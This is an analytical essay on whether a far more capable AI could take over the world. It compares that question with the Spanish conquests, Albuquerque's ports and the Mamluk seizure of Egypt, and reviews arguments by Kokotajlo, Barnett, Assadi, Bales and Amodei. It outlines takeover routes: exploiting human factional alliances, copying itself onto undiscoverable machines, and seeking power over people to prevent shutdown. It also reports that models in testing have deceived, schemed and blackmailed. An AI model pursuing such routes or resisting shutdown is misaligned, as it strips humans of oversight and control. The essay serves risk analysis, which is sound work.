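# Could a much more capable AI take over the world as human groups have taken and held power?

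## Hard power, coordination and the question about AI

In every large society, a few people govern many others who could overpower them in a fight. The Scottish philosopher David Hume found nothing in human affairs more surprising. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government*, from his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* (1742), that "Force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant what people believe about their government.

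Hume argues that people obey a government partly because they think it serves the general advantage about as well as any other they could easily put in its place, and partly because they think that their rulers have a right to rule and that owners have a right to their property. Fear explains less of their obedience than one might expect. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, so anyone who fears him must expect other people to carry out his orders. Even a sultan of Egypt, who might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, had to lead the mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, through their opinions.

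Hume's puzzle bears on whether AI systems could take control from humanity. If a few people can rule many while holding little force of their own, starting without weapons does not make an AI harmless. But Hume's rulers always needed other people to fight for them. An AI that could fight with machines would not, and his premise that force lies with the governed would then be false. Much of the disagreement over AI takeover arises because some people have the first situation in mind and others the second, and they usually argue from historical cases.

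### The terms

Hard power is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, as when an army collects grain at gunpoint instead of buying it. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge*, lists three ways of getting others to do what one wants: threats of coercion, payments, and attraction or persuasion. He mentions economic weapons alongside military ones, and many writers on international relations also count economic pressure as hard power. The narrower definition, which covers only force and the threat of it, suits the subject of takeover better because a central dispute is whether AI systems would take what they want or pay for it.

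A group has a coordination problem when each member would act if sure that the others would, but holds back because they are unsure. A thousand prisoners could overrun twenty guards, yet all may stay put because the guards would shoot the first few to move. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024), a study of Islamic political thought, models revolt in this way. Each citizen has a personal cost of revolting and joins only if that cost falls below a threshold. The revolt succeeds only if the average cost across the population is low enough. When everyone's cost is close to the average, either almost all citizens revolt or almost none do. A quiet population may therefore be neither weak nor content, and a small change in circumstances can tip it from quiet to revolt or back.

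A capability gap is the difference between two groups in planning, technology, speed and organisation. A modern state with aircraft, radio and a general staff is far more capable than a village militia, even where the militia has more men on the spot.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. If the systems that ran the world's armed forces and power grids stopped accepting human orders, and people could not regain control, that would be a takeover even if nobody died. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI takeover from a group of people using AI to seize power for itself.

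A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one agent or coalition to overpower all others together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into debates about AI. Clear historical examples are hard to find, though people often cite the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, where participants disagreed about this example. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it rapidly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage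 depends on the opposition, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may also have to be safe from every later attack.

### Two opposed inferences

Small groups have beaten far larger ones with advantages that look modest in hindsight. The standard example is the few hundred Spaniards who, with many local allies, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Attackers and defenders in such cases were equally intelligent. If a lead in weapons and organisation was enough, the argument goes, then adding a lead in intelligence and speed should be more than enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel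 laureate or statesman and able to take ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. He thinks that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Others base the argument more on numbers than on brilliance, since a company could run a very large population of copies of a single system.

Observers who draw the opposite conclusion start from how power is usually distributed. Wealth, military strength and business revenue are all unequal, but one holder rarely has nearly everything. These observers see no reason for AI systems to be an exception, since several developers will have built rival ones. An AI that attacked would face those rivals as well as humans. Bales points out that people could ally with some systems against others, and that war harms even the winner, so trade may be a less harmful way to get what others have. Guive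 Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, goes further and argues that the strong have reason to leave the weak alone even when victory would be easy. He gives the example of Alaska, which he estimates has roughly $1 trillion in wealth outside federal ownership. He argues that the other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and win any civil war that followed. In his view, they don't do so mainly because expropriation (taking a group's property without its consent or fair payment) would make every other owner fear the same treatment. He calls secure property a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to do so.

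Each inference has a gap. The argument from conquest assumes that the attackers won because of their lead in capability. Where allies, disease or quarrels among the defenders contributed much to the victory, a wider lead does not necessarily mean an easier victory, and an AI would need some equivalent help. The argument from Alaska is weaker in cases where the victims were easy to tell apart from everyone else. Assadi discusses the removal of the Cherokees from their land under President Andrew Jackson. He argues that it did the United States serious harm, because other tribes then had less reason to trust an American treaty. That may be so, but white Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next. A rule that protects only one group's property can be a focal point too, and Assadi accepts that AI systems might settle on property rights for AIs alone. He thinks this unlikely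 because he sees no reason why the natural division should be between AIs and humans rather than between mixed coalitions of both.

The two camps differ most in how suddenly they expect a lead to open. In the 2014 discussion that Grace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm could start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for an abrupt change in which resources matter. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them if what it owned suddenly became the resource that mattered. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and without rapid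 change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Assadi makes the same exception. If one system could defeat everybody alone, it would have no partners to reassure and no reason to respect property. He thinks whether that could happen depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. AI systems that improve their own software would set off an explosion of progress if r were above 1, but the improvement would peter out if r were below 1. From the data, he puts the odds that r has recently been above 1 at about even. He then lowers his estimate of an explosion to between 5 and 10 per cent, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it went on and the systems would have to generate all their own data. That figure is his personal judgement from data he calls extremely noisy, and much of his case depends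 on it.

### Could it win, would it try, and what would happen to the losers

Discussions of takeover often conflate three questions: whether AI systems could win a struggle for control, whether they would start one, and what would happen to people afterwards. The conquests are mainly relevant to the first question, since they help show whether a small force can win. The Alaska case is relevant to the second question, whether a force that can win will attack, but not to the first.

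Amodei is fairly confident that his imagined country could win, and he says the key question is whether it would choose to. Models in testing have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed, so he rejects the view that training AI systems to follow instructions keeps them from becoming dangerous. He also rejects the view that training inevitably produces a drive for power. He thinks that would follow only if a model pursued one narrow goal with perfect consistency, and the models Anthropic studies are much messier. He makes a weaker claim, that some of the many odd behaviours training produces may be both persistent and destructive.

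An AI's motive to attack also depends on what it would gain. Bales distinguishes power to do things, which comes from money, energy and technology, from power over people. Nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to want the first kind, but not necessarily the second. As he sets out the argument, an AI might seek power over people because controlling them could provide useful labour or stop them from switching it off, and force might achieve either better than payment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes both humans and AIs towards force. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. This is worse than a coordination problem, which mutual assurance can solve, because a side that was sure of the other's restraint would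 still gain by attacking. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that many small exchanges give each side something to lose.

Bales describes three conditions that the losers might face, any of which can occur without the others. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent everyday life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over how civilisation develops. An AI that wanted human labour could pay for it and leave people comfortable, yet they might have no say in where the world was heading. Extinction would normally bring disenfranchisement, but humanity could also survive and be disenfranchised. A historical case in which the conquered kept their houses but lost their government should therefore reassure someone who fears a massacre, but not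 someone who fears disenfranchisement.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The cases people cite differ in so many ways that either side can use almost any of them as evidence. Asking the same five questions about each case makes it easier to see which differences matter.

1. How much hard power did the dominant group have at the start? Soldiers who turn on their ruler already hold the weapons, while settlers or traders may have to acquire them. AI systems have no bodies, but Amodei notes that they could take over existing robots and vehicles or build new ones. Bales expects that people may themselves hand over military and economic systems because the systems are useful there. An AI in that position would look more like a palace guard than an invader.

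2. How wide was the capability gap? Gaps between human groups have been gaps in tools, knowledge and organisation, and the weaker side could in principle close them by copying. The gap that Amodei describes includes intelligence and speed of thought, which people could not copy in the same way. If outcomes in the human cases get steadily worse for the weaker side as the gap widens, that is some reason to treat AI as a more extreme case of the same kind. If the gap explains little, the analogy is weaker than either camp supposes.

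3. How well did each side coordinate? A small group that acts as one can defeat a large group that cannot, and it can also fall apart over the spoils. Assadi argues that intelligence alone would not cure this in AI systems. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree because each hides its true strength, or because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one cannot be held to its promise later. He allows that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do now.

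4. How far did the dominant group need the people it dominated? Rulers who live on taxes and labour have a reason to keep their subjects alive and working. They also rely on collaborators, the members of a subject population who work, fight or govern for them, and collaborators can withdraw their help. Need has an awkward relation to capability. Bales suggests that AI systems might have reason to control people only within a middle range, where they are strong enough to do it and still weak enough to want human labour or to fear human resistance. Beyond that range they would gain little by ruling people and would also lose one reason not to harm them.

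5. Did the two groups share a legal system? Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, as Assadi observes, and the man's stock is safe. He finds that expropriation which paid off for the stronger side often came from military encounters between groups with no law in common. He expects AI systems that grow up gradually inside human institutions to behave more like Amazon. The protection has a limit, since a party strong enough to win a war may also be strong enough to rewrite the law, as his own example of a constitutional amendment against Alaska makes plain.

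Assadi also finds that the stronger side tended to take more where the difference in sophistication was greater, and peoples separated by a very wide gap had usually developed apart, without common courts or treaties. It is therefore hard to tell from history whether the stronger side took more because of the gap or because there was no shared law. AI could be different, because a system far more capable than any person might still have started out under human law, working for a company that pays taxes and can be sued.

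## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century

Spanish and Portuguese soldiers shared no courts, treaties or ruler with the peoples they met in the Americas and around the Indian Ocean. Within about thirty years, forces of a few hundred to a thousand men had taken the capitals of the two largest American empires and several ports that mattered to Asian trade. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that these campaigns make an AI takeover more plausible than many people suppose. He wrote the essay for the research group AI Impacts. He says he is not a historian, and he took the events from Wikipedia. Historians describe some of the events differently, and some of the differences affect his conclusion.

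### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 without the governor's permission, which legally made him a traitor. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) puts his force at about 500 Spaniards, with fifteen horses for the march inland. He sent one ship to Spain with news of what he had found, then scuttled the rest so that nobody could turn back. He also left men at Vera Cruz, a new town on the coast, to meet any ships that came.

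Cortés was heading for Tenochtitlan, an island city of about a quarter of a million people and the capital of the Aztec empire. Its people, the Mexica, made other cities pay tribute every year or fight a war they would lose. Cortés soon learned through two interpreters how much the other cities resented this. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, a reference entry, describes how the interpreters worked in relay. Malinche, a woman whom the Tabascans had given to the Spaniards as a slave, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck translated that into Spanish.

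The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought the Spaniards briefly and then became their most important allies. Cortés wrote that he burnt more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one with over 3,000 houses, and that the Tlaxcalans submitted rather than lose their homes and families. Many hundreds of them were with him when he entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519.

Townsend finds no good evidence that anyone before the conquest told the story that the emperor Moctezuma let Cortés in because the Aztecs took him for a returning god. In her account, Moctezuma had apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed while they were still far away, and he knew by now that they won battles in the open. His larger forces might still have crushed them, but with immense casualties. The neighbouring cities put up with Mexica arrogance in exchange for peace, and they would turn on him if he could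 not win quickly on the edge of his own capital. His power rested on what his subjects believed about it, as Hume thought all rulers' power does.

Cortés claimed that he seized Moctezuma a week after arriving and governed through him for more than five months. Townsend doubts this because the Spaniards depended on the city for every meal. When the residents later stopped feeding them, the horses ate the straw mats off the floors. She thinks the arrest came only in April 1520, and that Cortés had a legal motive for dating it earlier. Charles V, the Spanish king, could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had already sworn loyalty, the later Aztec uprising would count as treason.

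In April 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast and won over its men. Meanwhile the soldiers he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred warriors dancing at a religious festival, and the city revolted. That summer the Mexica drove the Spaniards out, killing between 400 and 600 of them and at least a thousand of their Tlaxcalan allies on the causeways.

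Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more in early 1521. On 28 April 1521 he paraded his men and counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannon. Tenochtitlán fell on 13 August. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), written for Oxford University Press, the historian Matthew Restall points out that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Mexica, and many had been subjects of the empire they were attacking.

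### Peru, from 1532

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, by Kokotajlo's account. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war, in which Atahualpa had just defeated his brother for the throne. Pizarro got a meeting with the new emperor at Cajamarca by promising that he came in peace with gifts and useful information. There he ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him hostage. The Inca troops nearby pulled back, probably because the weapons were new to them and an attack might have got the emperor killed. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some Inca generals.

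Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control to 1572, forty years after Cajamarca. The Spaniards had installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion. The rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought each other.

The evidence is thinner for Peru than for Mexico. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories. It relays R. Alan Covey's warning in one of them, *Inca Apocalypse*, that few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule and that Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts. Covey finds that Andean soldiers and Afro-Peruvians fought alongside the various Spanish factions. Another of the eight books, by W. George Lovell, describes thousands of warriors from the Cañari, an Andean people, marching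 with the conquistador Sebastián de Belalcázar.

### The Indian Ocean ports

In 1506, eight years after the first Europeans sailed around Africa into the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the region's strategic ports so that nobody else could trade there. Kokotajlo says that Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers and got more reinforcements from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better in some respects, but not dramatically. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, but he often gained allies by taking sides in local conflicts, and Kokotajlo calls these allies crucial.

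Afonso's assault on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous when he says the plan was complete by that year. But Afonso did take and hold ports against much larger populations. He fought many of the battles on land, first storming a city from the sea and then defending it against counterattack.

His aim was also easier to achieve than the Spaniards', because a thousand men could defend a harbour fort but could not have governed an inland province. A fleet can feed and reinforce a garrison in a port for as long as it controls the water, and Portuguese warships could beat almost anything else afloat in the region.

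### What Kokotajlo concludes

Kokotajlo thinks the three campaigns show that someone who wants to take over the world does not first need more power than the rest of the world combined. He was arguing against the opposite view, which he attributed to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano among others. The conquerors held a minuscule share of the world's resources. Their technology and their strategic and diplomatic cunning were better than their opponents', but not by a great deal. They knew very little about the places they were attacking. They were also divided. Cortés had to fight other Spaniards, Pizarro's conquest turned into a civil war among the conquerors, and Afonso took the city of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival and eventually lost his post through intrigue at home.

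Kokotajlo doesn't believe that weapons alone explain the victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He also finds it improbable that the conquerors were all geniuses, since they came from one corner of Europe. He guesses, while noting that he isn't an expert, that they succeeded because they had practice. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. The people they attacked had no such experience and misjudged what the newcomers were willing to do.

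If that is right, an AI takeover would not need god-like technology. Better software for flying drones, breaking into computers, analysing military intelligence and writing propaganda might be enough. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for the experience that helped Cortés. He also expects that several AI systems could compete fiercely with each other and still end up in control.

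### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about forecasting AI, objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases explain the American conquests better than technology or strategy do. Many Europeans were immune to these diseases, while people in the Americas had no immunity. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his chosen heir, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war between the emperor's surviving sons. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century even though many African states were no better equipped than the Incas. Africans were already immune to Old World diseases, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine.

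Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that an empire that lost 90% of its strength to an epidemic would still have been vastly stronger than a few hundred Spaniards, so something else must explain the outcome. Barnett thought Kokotajlo was treating a society as if it shrank evenly. If most people have died, including many of those who gave the orders, the survivors may be unable to act together, and the empire could lose far more of its power than of its population.

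For Mexico, the dates mostly support Kokotajlo. Smallpox seems to have arrived with the Narváez expedition, by which time Cortés had already allied with the Tlaxcalans and lived in the capital for months. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, and Restall describes the defenders of Tenochtitlan fighting smallpox and starvation as well as the besiegers. But Cortés's allies were dying of smallpox too.

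The Spaniards tried only once to hold Tenochtitlan before the smallpox epidemic had done its damage, and they were routed. Smallpox, ten ships and a far larger allied army all arrived between that defeat and the victory of 1521. They came within about a year of each other, so it is very hard to say how the war would have gone if one of them had been missing.

Barnett's objection is stronger for Peru, because the epidemic there came before the conquest. Without it, Pizarro might have faced a long-established emperor who had not just fought a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars and other upheavals are common enough that a conqueror would not have to wait long for one. He temporarily added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He should probably have kept it for Peru. A ruler who has just won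 a civil war has many subjects who would be glad to see him captured, and it is hard to see how 168 men could have taken Cuzco if the Incas had united behind a new leader.

Afonso's victories are only a partial answer to the objection. They show that a thousand soldiers could capture a port from a larger population without help from an epidemic. But as Barnett noted, the Portuguese did not conquer the countries behind most of those ports. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. That is a fair point, but Malacca was still a single coastal city. None of the three campaigns shows a small force conquering a large inland empire that was free of epidemic disease.

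### How much the allies did

Local allies did most of the fighting for the Spanish in Mexico. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault on Tenochtitlan involved about 1,000 Spaniards, between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, and between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. These ranges are wide, but they suggest the two sides were roughly equal in size. So his first claim, though true of the force that landed in 1519, is misleading about the army that took the city.

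Many historians now describe the war this way. Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The books he reviews focus instead on why so many different people joined forces. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own political ends. A review on the history site Not Even Past describes the siege as a war among noble Nahua factions, during which leading families of Texcoco, one of the empire's own ruling cities, switched sides to ally with Tlaxcala. The pattern continued further south, where the Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas who joined the invasion of Guatemala far outnumbered the Spaniards.

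An outsider could exploit widespread resentment of the Mexica empire. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick put the population of the valley around Tenochtitlan at about 1.5 million and describe an empire that was still expanding and had not integrated the region. Its demand for captives to sacrifice made it hated. Many cities would have liked to see the Mexica beaten, but a city that rebelled alone could expect destruction. A new army that had already won battles helped solve this coordination problem by giving the discontented a force to unite around.

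The allies watched closely to see who was winning. At the end of June 1521 the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, about a tenth of the company, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied warriors then went home, but they came back in July. Restall links their return to the defenders' retreat into the last district of the island. Townsend notes that in Cortés's own account they returned just after news arrived that another ship had reached Vera Cruz, with powder and crossbows as proof.

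Spaniards were under 1% of the army, but that share doesn't measure how much they contributed to the victory. Townsend accepts that without allies they would have starved or been overwhelmed by greater numbers, but she argues that Spanish weapons kept the allies loyal. Cortés rewarded towns that submitted and burnt towns that received envoys from Tenochtitlan. Moctezuma had offered a year without tribute to anyone who stayed loyal, but that offer meant little to a village already occupied by armoured horsemen. The Tlaxcalans had been enemies of the Mexica long before 1519 and had not defeated them. Tenochtitlan would probably have survived 1521 if either the Spaniards or their allies had been missing.

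### The size of the advantage

Kokotajlo says the conquerors' edge was modest. Townsend agrees that the Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spaniards but sees a huge gap in military capability. After the Aztecs routed his forces in 1520, Cortés campaigned for several weeks and fought numerous battles before recording a death in his company. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows did little against metal armour. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a victory for the Spaniards.

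The Mexica adapted fast. They made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish boats into the shallows. Using Spanish weapons was harder. They forced captured Spanish crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them, but the bolts went astray. They also captured a cannon, but they had no powder and nobody who could fire it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from getting it back. The Incas had longer to learn, and Covey describes them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

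Other historians disagree with Townsend's emphasis on weapons. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires at stunning speed, and he questions explanations based on European superiority, including in technology. The disagreement matters for the comparison with AI because, if Townsend is right, Mexico is a case of a large lead in weapons overcoming greater numbers, and it is poor evidence that a small lead would have done the same. That could reassure someone who expects AI systems to have only a slight advantage over people, but not someone who expects a large one.

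Kokotajlo's claim about ignorance also needs qualifying. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, but he knew a great deal about the wider world. Educated Europeans could read a printed collection of reports from the Americas from 1511. Moctezuma had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats, and received news by messenger throughout the Spanish advance. Yet when he had priests and sages search their libraries for anything about the strangers, they found nothing. The Spaniards could learn about Mexico on the spot, while the Mexica had no means of learning about Spain. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that starts with hardly any information and learns quickly, but current systems learn from a large part of what people have written, so they would begin far better informed than Cortés.

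He is also puzzled that no local ruler took advantage of the quarrels among the Spaniards. In Townsend's account, the Aztecs tried to. Almost all the sources agree that Moctezuma's messengers learned of Narváez's arrival before Cortés did, and the Aztecs planned to use the split. But they were too late, because Narváez's men joined Cortés and left him stronger than before. Switching sides was easy for these men because they spoke his language and served the same king, and his side offered them a share of the gold. The two Spanish parties had quarreled over who should command the conquest, and neither gained anything by letting the Aztecs win.

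### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he chose his three cases because they succeeded. He says that he had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third story of the same kind, then looked for one and found it. He also denies that the conquistadors had a few successes among many failures. His successful search is some evidence that the first two cases were more than luck. But some attempts did fail, and one cannot learn how many by searching for another success.

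Pedro de Alvarado had been one of Cortés's lieutenants in Mexico. In 1534 he set out to seize the northern part of the Inca empire with thousands of Guatemalans and about 500 Spaniards, as many Spaniards as Cortés had landed with and about three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. According to Dyck's summary of Lovell's history of the expedition, Alvarado's men plundered their way inland and then crossed the snowbound Andes, where many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died of cold. On the other side he found that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. Almagro paid him to leave, with 120,000 gold coins according to some sources. The expedition shows that experience, horses and steel didn't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that the Incas could have stopped Alvarado, because he failed on account of the mountains and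 a Spanish rival.

Later in the century, Spanish missionaries founded a settlement on what is now the east coast of the United States. They relied on Paquiquineo, a Catholic convert whom the Spaniards called Don Luis de Velasco. According to The New York Review of Books, he waited until the boats had left, then led a rebellion that destroyed the settlement and killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast. Because the settlement was a mission and not an army, its loss is weak evidence of how well Spanish soldiers fought. But it fits Kokotajlo's idea about experience fairly well, since Paquiquineo knew the Spaniards well and this time they misjudged what the other side was willing to do.

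Cortés also nearly failed, on the causeways in 1520. Three famous successes are not enough to estimate the odds of such a venture, and any attempt to take base rates from history has the same problem.

### What carries over to AI

The alliances are the part of this history that applies best to AI. An outsider with little force of its own can enter a conflict between local rivals, become indispensable to one side, and end up ruling both. Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI takeover less as a war between humans and robots and more as a conflict between human factions, one of which has AI advisers. In this scenario, the faction with the advisers wins, but the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

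Allies can help a conqueror take power without wanting that result. The Tlaxcalans wanted Tenochtitlan beaten, and it was. When the city surrendered, as Restall describes it, Tlaxcala and Texcoco were poised to dominate the region, and the thousand or so Spaniards present were very far from controlling Mexico. The invasion wars went on for another 26 years, and Indigenous fighters still outnumbered Spaniards on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo leaves out this slow stage when he writes that Cortés ruled the place two years after he invaded. During it, the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with their allies, who could no longer enforce them. The same commitment problem would arise for any government that relied on an AI system to defeat a rival while the system's own power was growing, and for years the arrangement might look like a successful partnership.

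The Spaniards' position overseas carries over much less well to an AI. Kokotajlo treats the conquests almost as private ventures, because neither crown sent more than a fraction of its strength. Yet Cortés could lose half his men in a night and try again because ships kept arriving with soldiers, horses and powder. Townsend considers those ships more important than any weapon the Spaniards carried. The Aztecs could kill the Spaniards in Mexico, but they could not cut off the supply at its source or plan an expedition against Charles V in Spain.

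An AI system runs on chips, in buildings that people own and can enter, with electricity that people can cut off. Its opponents could attack these directly, whereas the Aztecs could not reach the things the Spanish depended on in the same way. This difference would be smaller if the system had copied itself onto machines that nobody could find, and smaller still if a powerful state protected the data centres because it wanted the system's help against its own enemies. Other countries would then have to get past that state's armed forces before they could switch anything off.

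## Soldiers who overthrow their rulers: the Mamluks and modern coups

Cortés had to cross an ocean and find allies before he could threaten an emperor, but a ruler's own soldiers are already inside the palace, with weapons the ruler paid for. The Mamluks, whom Hume called "mamelukes", were soldiers of this kind. In 1250 a group of them killed their sultan, and the regime that followed governed Egypt for 267 years.

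### Boys bought and trained for loyalty

"Mamluk" is Arabic for "owned". Islamic law forbade Muslim rulers to enslave freeborn Muslims, so from the ninth century they bought boys from beyond the Islamic world and raised them as elite soldiers. According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a 2025 essay that compares these soldiers with AI systems, the training lasted ten to fifteen years and covered administration and Arabic as well as warfare. The boys converted to Islam during their training, and their master freed them when it ended. Those he promoted became amirs, or commanders, with an income from a grant of land.

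Rulers wanted soldiers without local ties, because a commander from an established family had cousins, tenants and perhaps a claim to the throne, any of which might weaken his loyalty. A boy from the steppe north of the Black Sea had none of these. Most of the mamluks who reached Egypt in the mid-thirteenth century were Kipchaks, a Turkic people. Yosef (2012), in *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate*, thinks that the Mongol invasion had uprooted their families, so that enslavement cut them off from their relatives completely. They also rarely started families of their own before the age of thirty.

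According to the historian David Ayalon, a mamluk's remaining attachments were loyalty to his master and solidarity with his comrades, the other mamluks of the same master. He could not pass on his position, because his sons were born free and Muslim, and his land went back to the state when he died. In principle, a ruler could therefore promote a slave to high command without creating a rival dynasty.

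Solidarity among comrades was as useful for conspiracy as for battle. A plotter normally has to sound people out one at a time, and any of them may report him, but a mamluk had grown up with his comrades and knew which of them he could trust. They also had the same stake in the outcome, since a new ruler who distrusted one of them was likely to dismiss them all.

Mamluks were acting as groups well before 1250. In *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ*, Lev (2023) describes how, after the ruler of Damascus died in 1227, one of his amirs went over to the sultan of Egypt and brought many comrades with him. The sultan gave them 20,000 dinars and a large quantity of grain. He dealt with the amir instead of bargaining with each man, and the amir shared out the grain and some confiscated property according to rank. Ten years later another corps, the Ashrafiyya,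 lost its master and fled to Egypt, and in 1240 it helped to overthrow the sultan there.

Loyalty to the master was less dependable. The conspirators of 1240 gave the throne to al-Salih Ayyub, a member of the Ayyubid dynasty that Saladin had founded. Not long before, most of his own mamluks had deserted him when he lost Damascus, and he had spent seven months in prison. Lev finds it puzzling that he kept buying mamluks afterward. Later chroniclers explained that the Kurds and other troops had betrayed him too, so he may have thought the alternatives were worse.

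### The seizure of Egypt in 1250

Al-Salih had good reason to know that a private corps of mamluks could threaten a throne. As a young man governing Egypt in his father's absence, he bought 1,000 mamluks according to one chronicler and 400 according to another. Someone at court warned his father that al-Salih meant to take the country, and his father arrested several of his men and disinherited him. After the coup of 1240 made him sultan, al-Salih imprisoned the commander of the Ashrafiyya and gave the corps's land grants to his own mamluks. By 1241 most of his amirs came from his own household. He also created the Bahriyya, the corps that later writers blamed or praised for what came next.

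In 1249 Louis IX of France landed on the Egyptian coast with a crusading army. Al-Salih died that November in his camp at al-Mansura. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been his slave, kept the death secret with the help of the eunuch in charge of his mamluks. They sent for al-Salih's son Turanshah, who was living in exile beyond the Euphrates. In February 1250 about 1,400 French cavalry broke into al-Mansura, scattered through the streets and were wiped out. Turanshah reached the camp within a day or so of the battle, and the Egyptians later captured Louis.

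Turanshah then announced that he wanted to replace the people his father's government had relied on most. In early May his father's mamluks killed him.

The Mamluks had little to gain by waiting. New sultans commonly dismissed or imprisoned the previous ruler's men, as al-Salih had done, and Turanshah had told them he intended to do the same. Even if he had promised to keep them, he could have broken the promise once he had built up his own corps. Their training had made this commitment problem worse by teaching them to depend on one master, which left them without protection when he died.

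The killers did not claim power for themselves at once. Shajar al-Durr became ruler, and an amir named Aybak took command of the army. For three months, preachers said her name after the caliph's in the Friday sermon, which was how a Muslim city learned who governed it. She then married Aybak under pressure, and he took a royal title. A six-year-old Ayyubid boy served as nominal sultan until the new rulers put him in prison.

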